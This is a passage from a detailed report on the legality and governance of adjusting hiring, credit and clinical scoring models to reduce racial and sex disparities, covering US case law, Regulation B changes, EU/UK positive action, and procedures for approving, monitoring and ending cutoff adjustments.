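A large disparity does not meet that standard by itself, because the employer is liable only if the test is not job-related or if it refuses an equally valid alternative with less impact. New Haven had no evidence of either, and had not asked the exam's developer for the technical report on validity that its contract provided for. An employer whose audit finds an impact ratio of 0.6 similarly lacks this evidence until it has studied whether the score predicts performance and tested some alternatives.

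New Haven also argued that it could have weighted the written part of the exam at 30% and the oral part at 70%, instead of 60% and 40%. The city could then have considered three Black candidates. The U.S. Supreme Court found no evidence that the 30/70 weighting was equally valid, and added that changing the weights might have violated section 703(l).

In 1983 San Francisco's police department gave promotion exams with a multiple-choice test, a writing test and an oral test. After seeing that minority candidates did worse, the city changed the weights so that more of them ranked near the top. In *San Francisco Police Officers' Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (1989), Judge Noonan held that the city had discriminated by race and sex, though the court let the officers the city had promoted keep their posts. An employer that receives several sub-scores from a vendor and reweights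 them after comparing results by race would be doing much the same thing.

*Ricci* leaves more room for changes made in advance. The Court said that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It objected to changing the outcome for people who had prepared for an exam under announced rules.

The federal appeals court in New York applied that distinction in *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013). Buffalo had replaced a promotion exam with a new one, and the officer at the top of the old list sued. He lost because the city had objected to the test itself, not to one set of results.

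A hiring model that scores people every day has no obvious design stage. The nearest equivalent is to choose a date and apply the new cutoff only to applications received after it. No court has to accept that comparison, but this approach follows the Court's reasoning more closely than rescoring people who have already applied.

### Score bands

Employers sometimes treat all scores within a range as equal, which is called banding. The justification is that a test measures ability imprecisely, so someone who scores 93 may be no better than someone who scores 92.

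After losing the reweighting case, San Francisco gave new police exams and set the width of its bands with this formula:

band width = 1.96 × standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability measures how consistent the test's scores are, with 1 meaning perfectly consistent. For the sergeant exam, the band was 4.0 points wide and covered 52 of 747 candidates. If the top score was 95, the band included everyone who scored from 91 to 95. After the city promoted the top scorer, the band moved down to start at the next highest score.

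The city first planned to promote minority candidates ahead of others within each band, using race as the only criterion. The trial court rejected that plan but accepted one in which race was one factor alongside professional conduct, education, and training and experience. In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), Judge Wallace upheld the revised plan on appeal.

That ruling gives other employers only limited support. San Francisco was carrying out a court-approved settlement after admitting past discrimination, and planned to use bands for only 15 of 115 promotions. The police union raised section 703(l) too late, so the court did not decide whether the plan violated it.

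Posner decided that question nine years later, holding that banding is not in itself a forbidden adjustment by race. A school bands scores when it replaces marks with letter grades, which helps a student with 90 and hurts one with 89. But an employer that adopted bands to make Black candidates' lower scores seem higher would break the law. So the same bands could be lawful at one employer and unlawful at another, depending on why each adopted them.

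Grouping scores into bands does not always help the group with lower scores. In the Seventh Circuit's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2011), the city had hired firefighters at random from the top band of applicants, which started at a score of 89. The court noted that the city had conceded the cutoff's disparate impact on minority applicants, and that every batch of hires repeated that impact. The city could not justify the cutoff and lost.

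An employer that wants to band a machine-learned score also needs a different formula from San Francisco's. Most models give the same application the same score every time, so they can be almost perfectly reliable in San Francisco's sense and still predict job performance badly. The band would have to reflect errors in predicting performance, which the employer can estimate only if it has performance data.

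### Choosing by race within a band

Using race to choose within a band is riskier now than it was in 1992. In *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans in jobs that had traditionally excluded a group. In June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on such plans. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the withdrawal does not reverse the two decisions. However, employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

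The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reads the older cases narrowly. It says that employers may use race, at most, to remedy specific past discrimination, and that wanting a diverse workforce is not a defence. An employer with tied candidates would be much safer choosing by lottery or with a second job-related measure.

### Credit decisions and special purpose programmes

Regulation B generally forbids lenders to consider an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit decision. It therefore bars group-specific cutoffs for all kinds of loan, including those for which federal agencies no longer recognise disparate impact. The example lender could not approve group B applicants at 0.85 and require 0.90 from group A if the groups were defined by race or sex.

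The law treats age differently. A statistically sound credit score may include age as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over, and a lender may favour those applicants because of their age.

The main exception for race and sex used to be the special purpose credit programme, which let a lender offer loans or better terms to a group that its normal standards excluded. The lender had to explain in a written plan why the group needed the programme. These programmes gave lenders a lawful way to use something close to a group-specific cutoff.

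Since 21 July 2026, for-profit lenders have been barred from basing eligibility for new loans on race, colour, national origin or sex, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Programmes run by non-profits or backed by government are largely unaffected. For-profit lenders may still use religion, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance, but must now keep evidence for each borrower.

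Two law firms describe that evidence differently. Husch Blackwell says the lender must show that each borrower would otherwise get no credit or worse terms. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says the lender must show that the borrower would otherwise go without the credit because of the characteristic in question. Under Venable's reading, a lender that provided this evidence would come close to admitting that its ordinary standards discriminate, and few lenders would want to document that.

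A for-profit lender can still encourage particular groups to apply. Under the new rule, an advertisement welcoming applications from women does not count as discouraging men. Outreach increases the number of applicants from a group without changing how the lender judges them, but it does not help an applicant whose score is too low.

The CFPB's removal of the effects test may also make a race-conscious change harder to defend. Under *Ricci*, a well-founded expectation of disparate impact liability could justify such a change. A car lender that accepts the CFPB's view would expect no such liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it would have to rely on state law. A court might not accept state law as a reason for doing what a federal statute forbids. Mortgage lenders can still rely on the Fair Housing Act.

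### Using group data to design a neutral rule

Suppose the example lender compares approval rates by race and then lowers its cutoff from 0.90 to 0.75 for everyone. The lender doesn't consider an applicant's race when it decides on that application, but it used data on race to choose the cutoff. Scholars disagree about whether this is disparate treatment.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues worried that, under *Ricci*, an organisation might not be free to correct an algorithm after seeing its results by race. They took this as a reason to build in fairness before using the algorithm. The Office of Legal Counsel now objects to any neutral change meant to alter the racial balance.

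In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Pauline Kim replied to Kroll and colleagues that revising a model for future applicants differs from what New Haven did. The city took away results that particular firefighters had already earned, but no one is entitled to an employer's old model, so revising it takes nothing from anyone. Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that replacing a biased outcome measure or dropping an arbitrary requirement removes an unfairness and needs no special legal justification, even if race data revealed the problem. Giving an individual extra points because of race is a preference and requires such a justification.

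Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law does not forbid every use of race inside an algorithm. If an input predicts well for one racial group and badly for another, a model could use race to decide how much weight to give that input. This would make the score more accurate, but the model would need each applicant's race. Section 703(l) and Regulation B leave little room for using race this way in hiring and lending, so Hellman's argument is more useful in other fields.

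Kim's argument about future applicants fits *Ricci* better than the Justice Department's does, because the Court expressly allowed employers to consider racial effects while designing a test. The department's Office of Legal Counsel cites a 2026 Supreme Court redistricting case and Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's new admissions policy. The school had dropped its entrance exam partly to admit a more diverse class, and a federal appeals court had upheld the policy. Neither case concerned a private employer or lender, so the question remains open for them.

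The reasons an organisation records for choosing a cutoff will matter if someone sues. Singh and colleagues use a single cutoff because they consider group-specific cutoffs unlawful in credit and employment, but their formula for choosing it gives a weight, γ, to the gap between groups. If a lender set γ above zero and the groups were racial, its own records would show that race influenced the cutoff. The example lender could instead justify moving its cutoff from 0.90 to 0.75 on profit alone, because 0.75 earns more money, but it could not honestly give that reason if the change lost money.

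People disadvantaged by a neutral change may also bring claims. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that white and male applicants can sue for disparate impact on the same terms as anyone else. Venable expects some lenders to do less formal testing because a new model could improve results for one group and worsen them for another.

### Corrections that work through proxies

An organisation that cannot use race or sex might instead favour a neutral feature that is more common in the disadvantaged group. This can change the order of applicants within each group. Suppose a lender adds 0.05 to the score of everyone who rents, because more people rent in group B. With a cutoff of 0.90, a group B renter who scores 0.86 gets a loan, while a group B homeowner who scores 0.88 does not. Lowering the cutoff for group B would have approved the homeowner before the renter.

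Lipton and colleagues found this effect in a simulation of an employer's hiring, where a model without data on applicants' sex began to favour applicants with long hair. They argue that such corrections still treat people differently because of group membership, only less openly and less accurately. Some members of the group the correction is meant to help end up worse off.

The renters' bonus is also legally weak. Regulation B still forbids a lender to use a neutral criterion as an intentional proxy for a protected group, and records showing that the lender chose renting because of its racial pattern would be strong evidence that it had done so. If renters repaid more often than their scores suggested, the lender would have an independent reason for the bonus. A single lower cutoff for everyone avoids the problem because it doesn't change how applicants are ranked.

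### Race in clinical formulas

Doctors have long used formulas that include race. A 2009 equation for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated function falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose result would otherwise be 18 got 20.9, and had to become sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

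Kidney specialists adopted an equation for estimating kidney function without race in 2021, and the national transplant network banned race-based versions for determining waiting time the following year. From 2023, it required hospitals to find Black patients who had lost waiting time and correct their records. The correction was an adjustment for one racial group, but it restored time that specific patients had lost because of a race-based formula. An employer or lender raising one group's scores to match another's would rarely have such a direct justification.

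Removing race from a formula can also harm patients. Without race in the diabetes scores that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues examined, some Asian patients would miss screening likely to benefit them.

The regulation under Section 1557 allows for both decisions, because it requires hospitals to reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race but does not ban those tools. A hospital that recalibrates a diabetes score by race should therefore keep evidence that the new score predicts diabetes better in every group, and check whether a more direct measure, such as a blood test, would make race unnecessary.

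The case for using race is weaker when a hospital allocates something scarce. A hospital that reserved a third of the places in a care programme for Black patients would be refusing places to others because of race, and patients can sue over intentional discrimination under both Title VI and Section 1557. New York State took a related legal risk in December 2021, when it told doctors to count being non-white as a risk factor in deciding who should get scarce COVID-19 drugs. Courts dismissed the challenges without ruling on whether the policy was lawful, because the people suing could not show that it had harmed them. For the health-cost algorithm, a hospital can avoid the issue by using a second score to find the sickest patients of any race.

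### Positive action in the EU and UK

Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, can occur in credit and hiring scores. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender whose scoring system used sex, first language, age and place of residence. The lender had refused credit to a man who would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Accuracy may not be a defence in Europe either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's highest court struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on sound statistics.

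EU law allows some positive action, meaning measures to offset disadvantage. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. It accepted a similar rule in *Marschall* (1997) because the employer also had to consider each man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could prefer a less qualified candidate. A lower cutoff for women has the same defect if a higher score means a better qualification, and applying it automatically omits the individual assessment required in *Marschall*.

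Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets an employer choose between equally qualified candidates on the basis of a protected characteristic if people who share it are disadvantaged or under-represented. The employer has to decide case by case and cannot make this a routine policy. Cheshire Police tried to use the provision after treating all 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, because the candidates were not in fact equally qualified. An employer that created very wide score bands to prefer one group within them would probably lose for the same reason.

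A separate provision of the Act, which covers services such as credit, permits proportionate action to help a disadvantaged group. But a lender would have to show that advice, outreach or a lower cutoff for everyone would not be enough.

### Adjustments by field

The table assumes that the groups are defined by race or sex.

| Adjustment | US hiring | US credit | US healthcare | EU and UK hiring and credit |
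|---|---|---|---|---|
| One moved cutoff with an independent business or clinical reason | Generally allowed: same rule for everyone | Generally allowed: same rule for everyone | Generally allowed: same rule for everyone | Generally allowed: same rule for everyone |
| One moved cutoff chosen to narrow a gap | Contested: *Ricci* allows fair design, but the Justice Department objects to racial balancing | Contested: the lender ignores each applicant's group, but its motive may be challenged | Contested for race: Title VI forbids intentional discrimination | Generally allowed: it can reduce indirect discrimination |
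| Group-specific cutoffs, common score distribution or relabelling | Barred for test scores by section 703(l); other scores face the general ban | Barred by Regulation B | Contested: clinical need may justify a difference, but reserving scarce care by race is risky | Usually barred: positive action requires individual assessment or proof of proportionality |
| Recalibration by group | Barred for test scores, even if it improves accuracy | Barred by Regulation B | Generally allowed with clinical evidence | Usually barred as direct discrimination |
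| Cutoffs based on estimated race or sex | Barred for test scores: still an adjustment by group | Barred: still considers race or sex | Contested: errors also weaken any clinical reason | Usually barred as direct discrimination |
| Averaging over group values | Contested: a person's group does not affect the score, but the model uses group as an input | Contested for the same reason | Generally allowed if predictions remain accurate | Contested: few rulings |
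| Overlay favouring a trait common in one group | Contested: may be an intentional proxy | Contested: barred if the lender uses the trait as a proxy | Contested unless the trait has clinical value | Contested: needs an objective justification |
| Score bands | Generally allowed if based on measurement error; barred if adopted to raise one group's scores | Generally allowed: same bands for everyone | Generally allowed if clinically sound | Generally allowed if candidates in a band are really equal |
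| Preference by group within a band | Contested: depends on *Weber* and *Johnson* | Barred by Regulation B | Contested: same risk as reserving places | Allowed in narrow cases in hiring; contested in credit |
| Human review band for everyone | Generally allowed if reviewers ignore race and sex | Generally allowed on the same condition | Generally allowed | Generally allowed on the same condition |
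| Special purpose credit programme | Not applicable | Barred for new loans by for-profit lenders; largely unchanged for non-profit and government-backed programmes | Not applicable | No direct equivalent; positive action rules apply |

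## Approving, running and withdrawing an adjustment

A lawful adjustment can still go wrong if nobody works out who it will make worse off, compares it with a proper repair, or decides when it should end. The lender with 12,000 applicants, for example, has to decide whether to lower its cutoff from 0.90. We assume that the applicants apply over one year and that groups A and B are racial groups.

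### Six steps to a decision

1. Confirm the gap. The lender's impact ratio is 0.64, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.68, so chance does not explain it. The lender should stop and collect more data if a group is too small to measure, or if the interval includes the ratio at which it would act.
2. Find the cause. Here a strict cutoff on an accurate score produces most of the gap. If staff overrides were responsible, the lender should stop and correct those. If the score predicted the wrong outcome, it should look for a second score.
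3. Rule out adjustments that the law bars. Separate cutoffs by race are out, but a lower cutoff for everyone is still available. If no lawful adjustment would narrow the gap, the lender should stop and turn to the vendor.
4. Estimate the cost and who loses. A cutoff of 0.85 would add 1,900 loans, 285 defaults and $285,000 in profit a year. Nobody would lose a loan, although some new borrowers would default and could end up worse off. The lender should stop if the cost exceeds a limit it set beforehand, or if the change creates a serious gap for another group.
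5. Compare the adjustment with doing nothing, replacing the vendor and forcing a retrain. The lender should stop if one of these would give a better result about as quickly.
6. Decide, and record the reasons even if the answer is no. The lender should not go ahead until a named manager accepts responsibility for the adjustment.

For the fifth step, the lender might draw up a comparison like this one, with its own estimates of the timing:

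| Option | Time to take effect | Impact ratio | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0.64 | Whether applicants or state officials sue |
| Cutoff of 0.85 for everyone | 3 months | 0.79 | Whether people who score 0.85 repay as predicted |
| New vendor | 18 months | Unknown until tested | Whether the new score has a smaller gap |
| Retrain by the current vendor | The vendor decides | Unknown until tested | Whether the vendor agrees, and whether the same inputs reproduce the gap |

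If the lender kept the current cutoff for the 18 months it takes to change vendors, it would decline about 1,900 people from group A and 510 from group B who score 0.85 and would have repaid. It could lower the cutoff now and look for a new vendor at the same time.

Hospitals can use an audit to decide where to intervene. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* describes how NYC Health + Hospitals, a large urban hospital system, checked two models in its records system, one predicting urgent visits for asthma and the other predicting unplanned readmissions. The hospital system compared how often each model missed patients by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The gaps were widest by race and ethnicity for asthma and by insurance for readmissions, so it adjusted the models' cutoffs to reduce those two gaps.

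### How much accuracy to give up

Firms seldom publish how they set the cost limit in step 4. The four reports that Relman Colfax published between 2021 and 2024 as Upstart's independent monitor are an exception. Upstart can retrain its own model, but an organisation with a fixed model also has to decide how to set the limit when it considers an adjustment or a new vendor.

In the third report, Relman Colfax searched for less discriminatory versions of Upstart's model by removing inputs and changing the training settings. It focused on two versions, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

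| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be untrue.

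The monitor based its limit on the uncertainty in the existing model's performance. Upstart trains its model on four-fifths of its data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every fifth. The monitor used the variation between tests to estimate that the average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way. It would accept an alternative within that range, so it favoured Model 2 and rejected Model 4. Upstart instead compared the old and new models on the same data, so even a small loss of accuracy counted if it was consistent.

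Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor's limit would shrink from 10 points to about 5 if Upstart used 15 test results instead of 5, even though the money at stake would be the same. A limit stated as lost profit or extra defaults would avoid that problem. Relman Colfax argues that a lender cannot plausibly reject an alternative over a drop in performance that it tolerates elsewhere, for example when a model ages.

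Small differences in accuracy may not last. The monitor trained a simplified version of the model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This is weak evidence, because the monitor had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

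Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor could not recommend adopting Model 2. The company agreed to test for disparities before every update and to look for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90, but it rejected the monitor's limit on accuracy loss. In its final report, Relman Colfax warned that if a firm insists on equal performance, it will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". A lender and its auditor can avoid this deadlock by agreeing on how much accuracy loss is acceptable before either has seen the alternatives.

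### The approval file

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) sets out how UK banks that calculate capital with their own models should document overlays. The regulator expects a bank to justify each overlay, explain how it is calculated, and state when it will be reduced or removed. For important models, senior management or a risk committee should approve the overlay. An independent reviewer should check the data, reasoning and results, and look for the underlying fault in the model. The regulator wrote these principles to address errors in measuring risk rather than group disparities, but the same records suit both.

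The example lender's file for a cutoff of 0.85 might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Approve profitable applicants whom the 0.90 cutoff turns away |
| Data | 12,000 applications, with dates, model version and the source of the race data |
| Choice of cutoff | Chosen on the first eight months' applications, then tested once on the last four months' |
| Approval rates | Group A from 55% to 70%, group B from 35% to 55% |
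| Approval rates among those who would repay | Group A from 61% to 77%, group B from 41% to 63% |
| Expected losses | 285 more defaults a year, based on the vendor's scores because the lender has no outcomes below 0.90 |
| Legal review | Reviewer, date, and the federal and state laws considered |
| Owner | A named manager with authority to suspend the adjustment |
| Expiry | 12 months after the start, with conditions for earlier review |

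The purpose stated in the file has to be true, because emails showing that managers chose 0.85 to change the racial mix of borrowers would contradict it in court.

As in the Lending Club test, an impact ratio can improve without anyone benefiting, so the file should include each group's approval rate as well as the ratio. The example lender could raise its ratio from 0.64 to 0.80 by declining 1,125 more people in group A without approving anyone else in group B.

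The file also needs the rates for every group that is large enough to measure. In one of Narla's income tests, the model selected five racial groups at less than 0.8 times the white rate. After an equalized-odds adjustment, four of them were above 0.8, but the group labelled "Other" had risen from 0.42 to just under 0.8. A file that compared only Black and white people would not have shown this remaining shortfall.

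### Trial run and staged start

In a trial run, the lender applies the new cutoff to live applications and records the results, but still makes its decisions with the old one. It expects a cutoff of 0.85 to approve 67.5% of applicants. If 75% pass in the trial run, either the applicants or the scores have changed since the audit, and the lender should find out why before going further. A trial run can also reveal practical faults, such as missing scores or more approvals than the lender can fund.

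The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to compare a model's outputs from before and after an important change against actual outcomes. A trial run supplies both sets of outputs, but the lender cannot learn from it whether people who score 0.85 repay, because it is still declining them.

To measure the default rate among applicants who would be approved only under the new cutoff, the lender has to approve some of them. It could apply the new cutoff to a random half of applicants for three months, which would lead to about 240 additional loans. If 15% of those borrowers default, as the score predicts, the margin of error will be about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a default rate of 30%, at which the loans would stop being profitable. Only about 50 of the loans would go to group B, so the margin for that group would be about 10 points.

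Full results would take two years, but missed payments would give an early warning. Starting in a single region would be a mistake, because its racial mix or economy might differ from the rest of the country. The drawback of a random start is that two people with the same score get different answers. The lender could make up for this by inviting everyone it declined at 0.85 to apply again once it fully adopts the new cutoff.

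### Notices to rejected applicants

A cutoff of 0.85 would reduce refusals from 5,800 to 3,900 a year. The reasons in a notice must match the decision the lender actually made, so during a trial run the notice software must ignore the trial result. Once the new cutoff is in force, the people still refused will have lower scores on average, so the most common reasons may change.

Other adjustments require the lender to give new reasons for declining an applicant. If a reviewer declines someone because their bank records show irregular income, the lender must state that reason in the notice. If a lender converts scores before applying the cutoff, the conversion can cause a refusal, and software that explains the original score may not give a valid reason for it.

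When a vendor's platform handles the paperwork, the lender has to tell the vendor about the change. In an application to the CFPB, Upstart (2020) lists a notice of refusal among the documents that applicants on its platform typically receive.

### Monitoring with a running total

A gap can widen slowly without any single month looking alarming. Narla proposes a cumulative-sum rule, which adds up small excesses over time. It starts from a limit of 0.10 for the gap in selection rates and allows another 0.01 for minor variation. Each period, the organisation adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11, and an alert follows when the total passes 0.1. In the usual form of such a rule,

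new total = max(0, old total + gap − 0.11)

so a good period lowers the total, but never below zero.

| Period | Gap | Excess over 0.11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The alert comes in the fourth period. A gap that stayed at 0.12 would take 11 periods to trigger one, or nearly a year of monthly checks.

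Narla tested the rule on 21 adjusted models by simulating a gradual return of 60% of the gap each adjustment had removed. Nine models triggered an alert within two periods because the adjustment had never brought their gap below 0.1. Five more triggered one seven or eight periods into the simulated change. The other seven never triggered one, including a model whose gap rose to about 0.13 near the end. Nobody has tested the rule on real drift, and Narla calls it a proof of concept.

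The example lender would have to change the limit. At a cutoff of 0.85 it expects a gap of 15 points, so Narla's settings would produce an alert in the third month even if nothing had changed. It could raise the limit from 0.11 to 0.16, but the rule would then detect only a worsening gap, and the lender would still have to judge whether 15 points is acceptable.

Chance also matters more over short periods. With 1,000 applicants a month, chance alone would typically move the lender's gap by about four points, so a few unlucky months could set off a false alert. Quarterly checks would cut that to about 2.4 points but take longer to reveal a real change. Amazon's monitoring tool SageMaker Clarify, which Narla describes as an alternative, checks each period separately and sends an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. This method accounts for chance more directly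 but can miss a slow drift.

The lender should track approval and default rates for each group alongside the gap, because the gap can stay the same while approvals fall for everyone. After an alert, it makes sense to repeat the first two steps of the procedure before changing the cutoff, because the vendor may have changed the model or a marketing campaign may have brought in different applicants.

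### What to ask for in a vendor contract

The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other US bank regulators prescribes no contract terms for vendor models. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority applies its principles to vendor models too, and a bank's board remains responsible for the risks. A vendor's customer therefore has to negotiate for whatever it needs to run an adjustment safely.

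A lender that adjusts the cutoff on a vendor's model needs the full score for every applicant, including those it rejects, and a record of which version of the model produced each score. It also needs notice before the vendor changes the model. Suppose the vendor's scores are 0.05 too low, and the lender compensates by lowering its cutoff from 0.90 to 0.85. If the vendor then corrects the scores without telling the lender, the lender will start approving people who are riskier than it intended. A useful contract clause would require the vendor to give 60 days' notice and provide a set of past applications scored by both versions.

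The Upstart agreement is a published example of audit rights. According to the text from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Upstart had 30 days to sign a contract with the monitor, who could choose its own tests after consulting the parties and reviewing the data. The monitor also had to look for alternatives that would maintain the model's "predictiveness", and the parties later deadlocked on this point. A customer's contract should therefore define how much performance an alternative may lose. It should also require the vendor to keep the audited version available until the audit ends, because Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished.

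A duty to retrain is the hardest contract term to obtain. It could require the vendor to search for a less discriminatory version within six months if the impact ratio on an agreed test falls below an agreed limit. A right to end the contract without penalty may be easier to win, and it still gives the vendor a reason to act.

### Ending an adjustment

An overlay that works can remove the pressure to repair the model. Once the impact ratio is back within the limit, the monthly reports look fine, managers spend the repair budget elsewhere, and the vendor stops hearing complaints. UK banks have had a similar problem with their loan-loss models. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter* (2025), banks were still working through "multi-year plans" to improve or replace models with longstanding limitations, while the regulator urged them to check that their overlays were complete.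 This evidence is about accounting, so it only suggests what might happen with adjustments for group disparities.

One safeguard is to keep measuring the gap that the overlay covers. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to report results with and without each adjustment. Relman Colfax did this for Upstart and found that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 with and without the company's own overlays. The regulator also expects banks to set triggers that start a repair when an overlay lasts too long. If a bank keeps needing overlays for the same fault, it should consider whether the model's design is flawed.

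When an adjustment's approval expires, someone should have to decide whether to renew it, but the old rule should not return automatically. If the example lender's cutoff went back to 0.90 because nobody renewed the approval, the lender would again decline everyone who scores 0.85. It is safer to keep the adjustment running for a short fixed period and send the decision to someone more senior than the manager who owns the adjustment. To renew it, the owner would have to present current rates for every group, actual losses and progress on the repair.

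If the 0.90 cutoff was too strict, the lender can adopt 0.85 as its ordinary policy and review it yearly. But an overlay that compensates for a fault in the score should end when the vendor fixes the fault. The lender would then calculate the new score alongside the old one without using it in decisions, choose a new cutoff based on recent applicants, and remove the overlay on the day the new score takes effect. An employer should make the switch between recruitment rounds, so that the rules do not change for people it has already assessed.
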